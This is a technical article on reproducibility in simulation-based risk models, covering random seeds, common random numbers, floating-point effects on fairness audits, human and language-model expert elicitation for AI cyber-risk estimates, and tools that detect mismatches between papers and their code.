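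Seeds picked by hand can produce overlapping streams. In the toy generator, a seed of 2 gives 13, 4 and 7, then the same numbers as a seed of 7. Real generators have very long cycles, so overlap is much less likely, but *Parallel and other simulations in R made easy* (2013) warns that ordinary seeds are not guaranteed to keep streams far enough apart in very large simulations. It recommends a generator designed to supply separate streams.

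Simple bookkeeping errors are probably more common. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) audits every seed used in its conditional analyses and reports that two benchmarks shared random streams, so their results were not independent. It recommends drawing all future streams from a single tree of seeds.

### Comparing risk with and without AI

Often the figure of interest compares two estimates. Murray and colleagues, for example, report the ratio of the average risk when attackers have AI to the average risk when they do not. Both averages contain Monte Carlo error, which can exceed the effect of AI if that effect is small.

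Common random numbers reduce this error by using the same random draws in both scenarios. Let Y₁ be the loss in a simulated year with AI and Y₀ the loss without it. Over n pairs of simulated years, the variance of the estimated difference is

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / n

With independent draws, the covariance is zero and the two variances add. With shared draws, a year with a high loss in one scenario tends to have a high loss in the other, so the covariance is positive and most of the noise cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

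If the first step's probability were a tenth lower without AI in every simulated year, the expected loss would fall from $18.5 million to $16.6 million, and AI would account for the difference of $1.85 million. With 10,000 independent draws for each scenario, the standard error of this difference is about $0.95 million, and roughly one comparison in forty would show AI reducing the risk. With shared draws, the bracket becomes 1 + 0.81 − 1.8 = 0.01 times the variance of Y₁, and the standard error drops to $0.07 million. Independent draws would need about 180 times as many simulated years to match this precision. Real comparisons gain less from shared draws because the two scenarios are rarely perfectly correlated, as they are here.

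Using the same seed for both scenarios is often not enough to get this benefit. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why with a toy epidemic model. The program draws one number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease and, if so, a second to set the incubation period. It then draws another to decide whether person 2 catches it. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation draw, and person 2 gets the second number in the sequence instead of the third. Person 2's outcome may then change purely because the program skipped a draw. A simulation of individual cyber attacks would have the same flaw if it drew a number for the second step only after the first had succeeded, since AI changes how often the first step succeeds.

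Each scenario is still correct on its own, as Buffalo and colleagues stress, but the pairing between them fails. A separate stream for each type of event helps, but within a stream the same event can still get different draws in the two scenarios. Buffalo and colleagues therefore propose calculating each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that earlier events cannot affect it. Software cannot decide which events count as the same in both scenarios, so the modeller has to.

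Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, measured the benefit in disease models by comparing a single shared generator with matching seeds against their own method of aligning every draw. In a simulation of a treatment package that prevents deaths from bleeding after childbirth, alignment cut the number of runs needed for a given standard error 38-fold when the package reached 10% of women, and 3-fold when it reached 90%. In a simulation of HIV prevention, the programme appeared to cause infections in many pairs of runs from the single generator, nearly always because of misaligned draws. Alignment helps most when the real effect is small, which is also when a claim about AI's contribution to risk most needs it.

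### When the same seed gives different output

A seed fixes the output only if the software and the arithmetic stay the same. In 2019, R 3.6.0 changed how the language's standard sampling function turns random numbers into integers, so older scripts that use this function now give different samples from the same seed. If several processors share one generator, the order in which they draw numbers can vary from run to run, so the same simulated year can get different numbers each time.

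Two runs with identical draws may still produce different sums. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately and round after every operation, so the order of addition can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that adds up the results of several processors as they finish can return a slightly different total each time.

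In an average of 100,000 losses, this rounding affects perhaps the twelfth digit, which is far smaller than a Monte Carlo error of 1.2%. It can still change the file's hash, so a checker who regenerates the outputs should compare the numbers within a small tolerance. Rounding can have a larger effect when a program compares a number with a threshold. If rounding pushes the number across the threshold, the program may take a different branch and use an extra random number, which changes everything after that.

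Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how much such differences affect fairness audits, which test whether a model's decisions favour some groups over others. They kept the trained models, personal records, decision thresholds and audit code fixed and changed only how the computer executed the models. The records came from four public datasets on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmission. They tested three kinds of conventional statistical model and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, on hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple.

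The study separates changes that affect only the arithmetic of products and sums from the low-precision configurations that companies use to run models cheaply. Those configurations may also round the model's weights or use different software. The table shows how many of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions differed from a 64-bit reference.

| Arithmetic | Processor | Decisions changed |
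|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | NVIDIA H100 and RTX 4090, AMD MI350X | 0 on each |
| TF32, which rounds the inputs to matrix products to about three digits | NVIDIA H100 | 41 |
| TF32 | NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 39 |
| BF16, a 16-bit format | NVIDIA H100 | 448 or 586, depending on the software |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | NVIDIA H100 | 3,654 |

Under TF32, about the same number of decisions changed on both NVIDIA processors, but the two groups of people affected only partly overlapped. Some software uses TF32 by default on recent NVIDIA processors, even when the program declares its numbers as 32-bit, so a modeller may not know it is on.

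Changes to the arithmetic alone did not alter any audit verdict under the tests that Zhang and Chu had planned. When they weighted the records to represent the population, one gap between men and women rose from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one processor and 0.0503 on the other, just over the study's tolerance of 0.05. The low-precision configurations changed some verdicts. In FP8, the larger language model classified 54% of people as employed, compared with 45% in strict 32-bit arithmetic. The gap between men and women shrank from 0.0567 to 0.0417, so the model passed a test that it had failed in 32-bit arithmetic. But when Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the FP8 gap was 0.0541, which fails. They conclude that the audit depends on the configuration, not that FP8 is fairer.

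At the thresholds fixed in advance, every pass-or-fail verdict that changed had been so close to the tolerance that sampling uncertainty alone made it inconclusive. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment regulation, was the study's only regulatory test, and no configuration changed a verdict under it. Retraining had a larger effect than differences in arithmetic, and when Zhang and Chu retrained the small neural networks with a new seed, 6 of the networks' 60 verdicts changed.

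An organisation could exploit these differences by choosing the configuration in which its model passes, much as a modeller might choose a seed. Zhang and Chu want the auditor to name the permitted configurations before scoring begins, run each one at least twice, and report the full range of every statistic. This can require a lot of computation. On an H100, strict 32-bit arithmetic took more than four times as much processor time as TF32.

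These counts come from a fairness audit, so they do not carry over to Monte Carlo risk models. But in both, tiny numerical differences matter when a result is very close to a threshold. If a regulator set a limit of $20 million, rounding differences would not push an estimate of $18.5 million over it, though with 10,000 draws the estimate would be only about two standard errors below the limit.

None of this helps with a language model that runs on a provider's servers, because a seed set on the modeller's own machine does not control the computation there.

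### Results that need no seed

The invented model's expected loss and the bowtie model's average can both be calculated directly from the inputs, without simulation. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, includes a worked example that calculates all its intervals and expected losses exactly, using only Python's standard library. According to its documentation, there is no random number generation "and therefore no seed".

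Exact calculation can handle more than simple products. Once the two success probabilities in the invented model are fixed, the yearly loss is lognormal, and a standard formula gives the chance that it exceeds any chosen amount. A computer can average that chance over a fine grid of the two probabilities to get percentiles to many digits. If the model draws a new loss for every successful attack, the yearly total is a sum of a random number of losses. Shevchenko gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of such sums and reviews numerical methods that calculate the whole distribution almost exactly.

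Disagreement between experts need not prevent an exact average either, but each expert's expected loss has to be calculated before averaging. Murray and colleagues draw all the values in a simulated case from one expert at a time, because an expert who gives a high estimate for one quantity may do so for others. Suppose one expert puts the chance of success at 0.1 and the damage at $1 million, and another puts them at 0.5 and $5 million. Their expected losses are $0.1 million and $2.5 million, which average $1.3 million. Averaging the inputs first would give 0.3 × $3 million, or $0.9 million.

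Sampling is worthwhile when a model has many uncertain inputs that interact, or when events unfold over time and affect one another. A grid with 100 values for each of ten inputs has 10^20 points, far too many to calculate. The error of a simulated mean depends only on s and n, however many inputs there are.

Even then, a simplified version of the model may have an exact answer that the modellers can test their code against. Confusing the mean with the median gave the wrong figure of $6 million. Running more seeds would only make that figure look more certain, but comparing it with the exact $18.5 million would expose the mistake at once.

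## Inputs from experts and language models

An exact calculation can confirm that the code handles Beta(2,8) correctly, but not that Beta(2,8) sensibly describes how often attackers get into a network. Few records exist for such quantities, so modellers often rely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning experts' judgement into probabilities or ranges. This judgement is the hardest part of a risk model to reproduce. Rerunning a program with the same seed repeats its random draws, but a panel that meets again a year later may answer differently because its members have read new reports, used newer AI systems and heard each other's views.

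Murray and colleagues published nine cyber risk models in December 2025. They asked human experts about one of the models and used a language model to simulate experts for all nine. For the model covered by both, the human and simulated answers led to very different estimates of risk.

### From attack scenarios to questions

Each of the nine scenarios combines an attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to a leading state that steals secrets. The team chose the scenarios with the help of four cybersecurity experts, favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.

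Every scenario has the same four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team divided the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. The team used incident data and threat reports for a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI, and one expert reviewed each model.

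For its questions about AI, the team took a scale of ability from two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to find them. Five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark represent five levels of AI ability. A typical question is how likely a given attacker is to complete a given step with an AI that can solve a particular task and all easier ones.

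Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, which is a rough measure of difficulty. BountyBench has no equally reliable measure, so language models ranked its tasks in four ways, the researchers merged the rankings, and an expert checked some of the results. The experts therefore judged AI on a scale that was based partly on language models' judgements.

### Nine people, fifty estimates each

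The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, in which a moderately skilled criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. The scenario has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI, so each expert had to give 50 estimates and then revise them in a second round. To save time, the team did not ask about steps that succeeded at least 85% of the time in the baseline. SaferAI estimates that the exercise cost about $10,000 and took about eight weeks.

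For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, their confidence that the truth lay between those two values, and written reasons. Between the rounds, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. This procedure, called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), is a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's views, and then revise their answers.

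Some experts gave odd answers that an average would hide. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI. The experts also seem to have used their ranges differently. An expert who is properly unsure when disagreeing with the group should give wider ranges for answers further from the average. The correlation between distance and width was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another.

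### Fitting and sampling the answers

The team then fitted a distribution to each answer. For probabilities it used beta distributions, like those in the invented model. Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural ceiling, so for these it used the PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b. If m is the most likely value, the mean is

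(a + 4m + b) / 6

The expert's best guess is m. A fitting program chooses a and b so that the expert's plausible range contains the share of the probability that the expert stated. If the expert is 80% confident in the range, the other 20% of the probability lies outside it, and anyone who refits the distribution needs to know how the team split that 20% between values below the range and values above it.

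The range affects the mean as well as the spread. If an expert's best guess is 400 attempts a year and the fitted limits are 200 and 1,200, the mean is 500. With the same best guess and limits of 300 and 500, the mean is 400.

The simulation draws each case from one randomly chosen expert, so each of the nine supplies about a ninth of the results, but one expert with very high estimates can account for most of the average. If eight experts' answers implied an expected loss of $10 million and the ninth's implied $200 million, the average would be about $31 million, compared with $10 million without the ninth. The real panel's results were also heavily skewed, with a mean above the 75th percentile, so the headline figure may depend a lot on which nine of the 43 people invited accepted.

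Anyone with the nine answer sheets and the fitting code could regenerate these distributions and the total risk, apart from sampling error, but not the answers themselves. The closest test of the answers is a replication with a second panel, and two panels can give very different answers. In a pilot from March 2025, some of the same researchers asked two groups of experts how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with AI at five levels of capability. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, calculate that the two groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points on a typical question.

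### Simulated experts

Nine models need thousands of estimates, and Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that few people know both AI and the field at risk. The team therefore had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates in the role of five cybersecurity specialists, each described in a short text called a persona. The team ran one round per persona, because a second round had made little difference in early tests. A human expert then checked all the estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

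On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. For example, if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 60% lower, their product would be about one-sixteenth as large. In the full model, the increase in risk due to AI was larger with the human answers at both levels of AI that Murray and colleagues compared, in places by more than a factor of ten.

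The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task. This was inconsistent with the prompt, which said that such an AI could also solve every easier task. The human experts' estimates rose more steadily with task difficulty, but this may be because they saw all the tasks at once and put their answers in order, rather than because they had better judgement.

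In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. These experts also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same, as in the example of 400 attempts. If the means for attackers, attempts and damage each fell by a fifth for this reason, the estimated risk would fall by about half, and a reader who saw only the final chart could easily mistake the drop for an effect of AI.

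The December report promised to release the prompts and code for the simulated panel and an interactive tool for viewing the results. SaferAI has since released the code, presumably with the prompts, since it could not run without them. It is unclear whether the interactive tool is public. SaferAI also said that all nine fully estimated models would follow within months. Lorenz and Fritz count this study among the few that have published individual human experts' estimates.

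### One question with two readings

Lorenz and Fritz used those individual answers to test the ransomware elicitation again with two other language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI report, so the test was not fully independent. Each model played five personas over two rounds, with a language model as mediator. The test took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 for GPT-5.1 and $76 for Opus.

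Both simulated panels estimated a far lower average ransom than the human experts did. The information sheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. Multiplying the two gives about $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing. The question did not specify which of the two averages to estimate. The human experts used $550,000, while four of the five personas in each simulated panel started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to ask explicitly about victims who pay. The table shows the median first-round answers, in thousands of dollars.

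| Panel | Wording | Weakest AI | Strongest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Original | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1 | Original | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1 | Clarified | 575 | 700 |
| Opus 4.1 | Original | 175 | 575 |
| Opus 4.1 | Clarified | 575 | 1,000 |

Either reading can give the right total if the rest of the model matches it. For 100 successful attacks, the expected ransom is 100 × 0.3 × $550,000, or $16.5 million. A modeller who mistakes $550,000 for the average over all attacks and leaves out the payment rate gets $55 million. One who applies the payment rate to $165,000 counts it twice and gets about $5 million.

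The $165,000 figure is 70% below $550,000, and 70% is also the largest gap that Murray and colleagues report between simulated and human estimates of quantities. The same misreading might explain both gaps, but neither paper makes this connection, and the earlier estimates came from a different model with different prompts.

The written reasons were not always enough to find the cause. Those from Opus mentioned only changes such as "modest increases", while the calculation appeared in its reasoning trace, the working text that a model produces before its answer. The problem became harder to see in the second round. One Opus persona had started from $550,000 and answered $575,000, but it cut its answer to $275,000 after seeing the mediator's summary, because the answer was an outlier. A record of only the final answers would have shown a panel moving towards agreement on the wrong reading.

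Other gaps remained unexplained even with full records. For the strongest AI, the human panel's median estimate was 30 criminal groups, up from a baseline of 10. GPT-5.1's median was 27 and Opus's was 175, even though both language models cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market.

Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model therefore provide much less information than five independent experts would, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

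### Replay and fresh queries

A checker has two ways to repeat an analysis that used a language model. A replay reruns the later steps of the analysis on the saved responses. A fresh query sends the prompts to the language model again and collects new responses. The replay should match the published result exactly, but it cannot show whether the language model would give similar answers again.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) reports an experiment in which two separate sessions of the language model GPT-6 Sol judged whether an AI agent should have been allowed to take each of 72 actions. The sessions agreed on all 72. The paper acknowledges that its released code replays the analysis from the saved labels without calling the model again, and that the exact model version and the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into a response, were unavailable. Readers can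 therefore recount the agreements but can't rerun the judgments under the same conditions to see whether the sessions still agree.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) measured how much fresh answers vary. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, using the exact wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. He put the question five times at each reasoning setting a model offered, making 3,330 calls for about $35. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models lay between 3.5% and 15.8%.

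Kauk's measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation. Here it is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between models and settings, as opposed to differences between repeated runs of the same query. For single answers it was 0.54, so nearly half of the variation came from asking again. Averaging five runs divides the variation between runs by five, which raises the share to

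0.54 / (0.54 + 0.46/5) ≈ 0.85

A risk modeller who asks a language model once and publishes the answer is relying on a rather noisy estimate. Averaging five answers gives a much less noisy one, and five queries still cost very little. The median over all 241 models should be even steadier, as long as the models do not change.

The study's records are unusually complete. Kauk prints the whole prompt and shares the raw responses and code on GitHub, along with the reason for including or excluding each of 344 candidate models. The main gap is that Kauk left the sampling settings at each provider's default, and the service that relayed the queries chose which provider's computers would answer. For 60 of the 241 models, the valid answers came from more than one provider. A fresh query with the same prompt could therefore run under different conditions.

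Repeatable answers can also share a common source. In 18% of the explanations, the language models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, and Kauk thinks the 10% figure probably reflects what people have written. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question disagreed far more, with the middle 90% of their answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Treating 241 language models as 241 experts would greatly understate the uncertainty about the risk.

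### What to record

These cases suggest what modellers should keep whenever an input comes from a person or a language model.

| Record | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Wording of every question, with the information sheet | Find a question that has two readings |
| Each participant's answers from every round | Refit the distributions, leave out one expert, see who moved towards the group |
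| Written reasons and any reasoning traces | See which figure an answer started from |
| Refusals and exclusions | Judge whether the nine who accepted resemble the 34 who did not |
| Prompts, personas and the order of the options | Send the same query again |
| Model version, provider, date and settings | Look for a cause if a fresh query gives a different answer |
| Raw responses | Replay the analysis and check how the program extracted the numbers |

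The rule for extracting numbers from responses matters because language models do not always follow formatting instructions. Kauk asked for a reply containing only structured data, but 419 of the 3,220 valid responses had other text around the data, and another 110 calls gave no valid answer. A different extraction rule could have kept or dropped different responses.

### When the model is gone

SaferAI's simulated experts depend on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which users can reach only through a hosted service. Anthropic can change or withdraw the model, and the prompts and code would then run only on a different one. Replay will still work if SaferAI kept the responses. Querying a newer model would be a replication, and its results could differ from the originals as much as GPT-5.1 and Opus differed on the number of criminal groups. A newer model may also have been trained on the published estimates,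 so a close match might be due to memorization. Lorenz and Fritz avoided this problem in the ransomware test by choosing models whose training data ended before the study came out.

A modeller who learns that a provider will withdraw a language model can send the same questions to the old model and its replacement while both are available. Comparing the answers measures how much of any later change is due to the switch.

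Open-weight models offer more lasting protection because anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy of the published parameters and run it indefinitely, with only small numerical differences between processors. Of the 241 models in Kauk's study, 119 had open weights. Open-weight models need not be much worse at this kind of task. Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on a question with a known answer by asking them to predict an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from the results of other agents. Across three benchmarks, the average errors of two hosted models, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, ranged from 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, and those of two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, from 4.0 to 6.3. But Lorenz and Fritz compared only the hosted models with human panels, so it is less clear how open-weight models would do on quantities that nobody can observe.

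### Experts' privacy

Human experts, unlike simulated ones, have privacy to protect. A security consultant may not want clients to read a frank estimate of how often defences like theirs fail, and an employee may not be free to disagree with an employer in public. Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a small panel. With nine people from a narrow field, a single remark about a past job could identify someone.

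Large studies can keep individual participants anonymous. The organisers of the 2023 survey of AI researchers posted anonymised individual answers on OSF, a public research archive, and Kauk took the researchers' figures from there. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. MIT's *Delphi findings* website has interactive charts of expert ratings for 24 AI risks, with the distribution of probabilities for each risk and comments from the experts.

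Group distributions are not enough to regenerate a model like SaferAI's, which draws all its factors from one expert at a time. A reader has to know which estimates of damage and success came from the same person. Replacing each name with a fixed label, such as "Expert 3", keeps that connection. The experts' written reasons are harder to anonymise. The modellers can cut identifying details or publish the reasons separately from the numbers, but then a reader may no longer be able to match each reason to its number, which is how one would find a misread question. It is best to agree with the experts on what to publish before the first round, because someone who has answered in confidence may refuse later.

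## How a manuscript and its code come to disagree

Modellers can keep a perfect record of their inputs and still misdescribe what their code did with them. A paper-code mismatch is a difference in substance between the calculation that a manuscript describes and the one that the released code performs. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, collected 92 real cases, most of them from AI research, and sorted them into three types:

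- A difference, where the code does something other than what the paper describes.
- A paper omission, where the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out.
- A code omission, where the paper describes a step that is missing from the code.

In just over half of the cases, the code did something different from what the paper described. In one of them, the paper describes multiplying the signals in a neural network by one computed number and adding another. The code first squeezes both numbers to between 0 and 1, which limits how far they can change the signals.

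### The three types in the invented model

Suppose the manuscript for the invented attack-chain model reports an "expected yearly loss", but the code multiplies the 60 successful attacks by the median loss per attack, $100,000, instead of the mean, $308,000. The code then gives $6 million instead of $18.5 million. Changing "expected" to "median" in the text would not fix the mismatch, because the median yearly loss is about $4.4 million.

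As an example of a paper omission, suppose a programmer caps the mean loss per attack at $1 million to reduce how much the average varies from seed to seed, and nobody tells the person writing the manuscript. The cap lowers the expected yearly loss from $18.5 million to about $13.2 million, so anyone who reimplements the model from the text will get the higher figure instead of the one the released code produces.

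An omission from the code can be harder to notice. The manuscript might specify a correlation of 0.5 between the two step probabilities, which implies an expected loss of about $21 million, while the released code draws them independently. If the modellers ran a version with the correlation but released an older one without it, the published figure is about $21 million and a rerun gives $18.5 million. But if they never programmed the correlation, the published figure is also $18.5 million, so the rerun matches it and doesn't reveal the omission.

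### What the definition leaves out

Baumgärtner and Gurevych do not count bugs as mismatches, because they regard bugs as independent of the paper's description. By that rule, the same published figure of $6 million is a mismatch if the modeller chose the median and loosely called the result "expected", but only a programming error if the modeller passed $100,000 to the wrong function.

They also exclude default settings that differ from the paper's, as long as a user can select the paper's values. But if the invented model's code defaulted to a log standard deviation of 2 instead of the manuscript's 1.5, a reader who ran it without changing the settings would get $44 million.

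The last exclusion covers routine technical details, such as a small number that programmers add to a denominator to keep a calculation stable. These details can greatly change a risk model's results. For example, a program might raise every probability below 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 to avoid numerical problems with logarithms. A catastrophe with a yearly probability of 1 in a million and a cost of $100 billion would then add $10 million to the expected yearly loss instead of $100,000.

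These exclusions make sense for a study of how faithfully papers describe their methods. But a reader of a risk estimate mostly wants to know whether the number matches its description, so the broader view seems better here. Text and code have disagreed outside invented models too, in the AI 2027 timelines forecast and in METR's time-horizon estimates.

### Where mismatches come from

Often one person writes the code and another writes the text. For example, the programmer might say that the model uses "a typical loss of $100,000", and the co-author might write "average loss". Authors also simplify their descriptions to keep them readable. Giving both jobs to an AI agent does not prevent these mismatches. *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents an autonomous AI research system, includes an audit of 75 AI-written papers. The code for one of them, which describes a system called STAR, does not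 implement the method in the text.

Late changes are another common cause. A parameter may appear in more than one file, and changing it in one leaves the old value in the others. Suppose the modellers raise the log standard deviation from 1.5 to 2 in the script for attackers with AI, but forget the script for attackers without it. If both scripts used 2, the expected loss would be $44.3 million with AI and $39.9 million without it, so AI would add $4.4 million. Because the second script still uses 1.5, it gives $16.6 million, and AI appears to add about $28 million.

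A separate script often draws the figures. If it reads a results file saved in March, it will still plot the March losses after the modellers rerun the model in June and save the results under a new name. The final manuscript then has a table from the June run and a figure from the March run, and each looks fine by itself.

Authors who copy numbers by hand can make the same kind of error after any rerun, and reviewers may not stop these errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested papers written by AI agents that type in their own numbers. When five numbers were wrong, AI reviewers quoted the wrong numbers in more than 90% of reviews but lowered the score by at most about 3 points out of 100.

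A mismatch can also develop after publication, when the owner of a web model or repository updates it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, compares papers with their code at a fixed revision. It uses a separate class, "version-skew", for repositories whose code is a later generation than the one in the paper. Without this class, an author who improved a model after publication would appear to have misdescribed it.

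Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, looked for causes in bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data. They took papers from recent issues of three journals and had 44 codebases after excluding five papers with dead links to their code. For each sentence about methods, a trained language model scored how well each function in the code carried it out. They counted a sentence as potentially inconsistent if none of the ten most relevant functions scored at least 0.5. On average, 22.4% of a project's methods sentences were potentially inconsistent.

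This percentage is a rough estimate. When the researchers checked ten projects by hand, the tool's results were correct for 79% of the sentences on average, but for only half in its worst project. The method also starts from the sentences, so it cannot find a step that exists only in the code.

Xu and colleagues then assigned each confirmed inconsistency from the ten projects to its most likely cause:

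| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authors thought the detail was not essential | 55% | The release has the trained model but no training code |
| Mistakes in development or release | 27% | The text has image patches 256 pixels wide, the code 112 |
| Code depends on resources the authors could not release | 18% | A filtering step ran on the authors' own server |

In one case, the code lacked part of the training method described in the paper because the authors had uploaded an earlier version by mistake, which they confirmed when Xu and colleagues wrote to them. In most cases, though, the authors had apparently decided not to release the missing part. For a risk model, the missing part might be the script that fitted Beta(2,8) to the experts' answers.

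### How well AI systems find mismatches

Baumgärtner and Gurevych found their 92 real discrepancies in complaints on GitHub and in published attempts to reproduce papers. To cover other fields, such as physics and statistics, they had GPT-5 plant another 543 in real research code. They then gave 22 language models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. A separate language model judged whether the list included the known discrepancy.

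The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real cases (46.7% recall). GPT-5 found 70% of the planted cases, but it had planted them itself. Paper omissions were the hardest to find. A sentence in a paper gives the model something specific to look for in the code, whereas code is full of details that no paper needs to mention.

Some of this success may not have come from comparing the paper with the code. When the models received only the code, they still found about half as many of the real cases as they did with both. Code often comes with a summary of the paper, and some of the papers may have been in the models' training data. Most of the leading models also did worst on the newest papers.

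*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix the one-sided search by dividing the work among several AI agents. One agent lists the claims in the paper, and another looks for the code that implements each claim. Other agents start from notable steps in the code and look for a description of each in the paper.

Searching in both directions tends to produce false alarms for two reasons. First, a paper may describe a step so generally that several implementations would fit, and the agent reading the code may object because it assumed a different one. Another agent therefore checks whether anything in the paper supports the objection, and the two can go through two rounds of this. Second, an agent starting from the code may report unimportant steps, so Dude filters them by their relevance to the paper's subject. For example, storing a model's weights in 8 bits is central to a paper on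 compressing models but trivial in one on a new way of classifying images.

The table shows results with GPT-5.4. Precision is the share of reported discrepancies that were valid. The last two columns come from a separate test on 20 recent conference papers.

| Method | Recall on the 92 cases | Precision | Valid reports, recent papers | Invalid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 58.7% | 91.5% | 29 | 3 |
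| Several agents without the safeguards | 75.0% | 74.2% | 46 | 21 |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 45 | 3 |

Without the filter, Dude's precision fell to 74.3% while its recall barely changed, so the filter seems to prevent most false alarms. Some of the improvement over 46.7% comes from using a newer model, because GPT-5.4 alone reached 58.7%, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges. Nobody knows how many discrepancies the 20 recent papers contain, so the test on those papers shows that Dude raises few false alarms but not how many discrepancies it misses.

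Other studies with recent models show why auditors need to read the code as well as run it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited 96 repositories that AI agents had produced along with research reports. In 33 of them, the code reproduced the reported numbers, but in 8 of those 33 it was inconsistent with what the report described.

In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used GPT-5.5 to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers before publication. Human reviewers approved 20 of its complaints, 14 of which involved missing code. The authors and reviewers settled all 20, though in some cases nobody had fully reproduced the result. An AI-assisted analysis in the ReproBridge study recorded 238 contradictions between papers and code, but humans have not validated them.

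None of these studies tested risk models. The language models did better when they had less to read, so a thirty-line risk model should be easier for them to check than the typical *SCICOQA* codebase, which is thousands of lines long. A risk model that short could still contain a paper omission such as the $1 million cap.

### False alarms and missed cases

Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider a missed mismatch worse than a false alarm, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but a missed mismatch gives false assurance. Suppose a manuscript contains five mismatches and a tool has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so a reviewer who corrects only what the tool lists will usually miss at least one.

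This argument only works if there are few enough false alarms for someone to read them. One tool that Shen and colleagues tested found all 28 repositories with inconsistencies, but it also flagged 66 of the 68 sound ones. Their own system found 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 sound repositories, which makes it much more useful despite its lower recall.

The wording of the task can greatly change the number of false alarms in an automated audit. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6-terra check programs written for individual steps of scientific problems, and used scientists' tests to determine which programs were correct. At first, eight readings flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, partly because the auditor flagged programs for a single step as failing to solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step,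 these rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. At the lower rates, if a risk model had 40 steps and four were wrong, the audit would flag about three of the errors, miss one, and raise about 13 false alarms.

Some false alarms occur because the checker overlooks existing code. In the bioinformatics study, the tool marked a calculation as missing because the authors had written it directly into a script instead of a separate function. At the conference, an agent reported missing code that a human reviewer then found elsewhere in the repository. When a checker writes new code from the paper's description and gets a different result, the error may also be the checker's. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) uses this method in social science and has separate categories for papers that misdescribe their code and for agents that misread the paper or fail to follow it.

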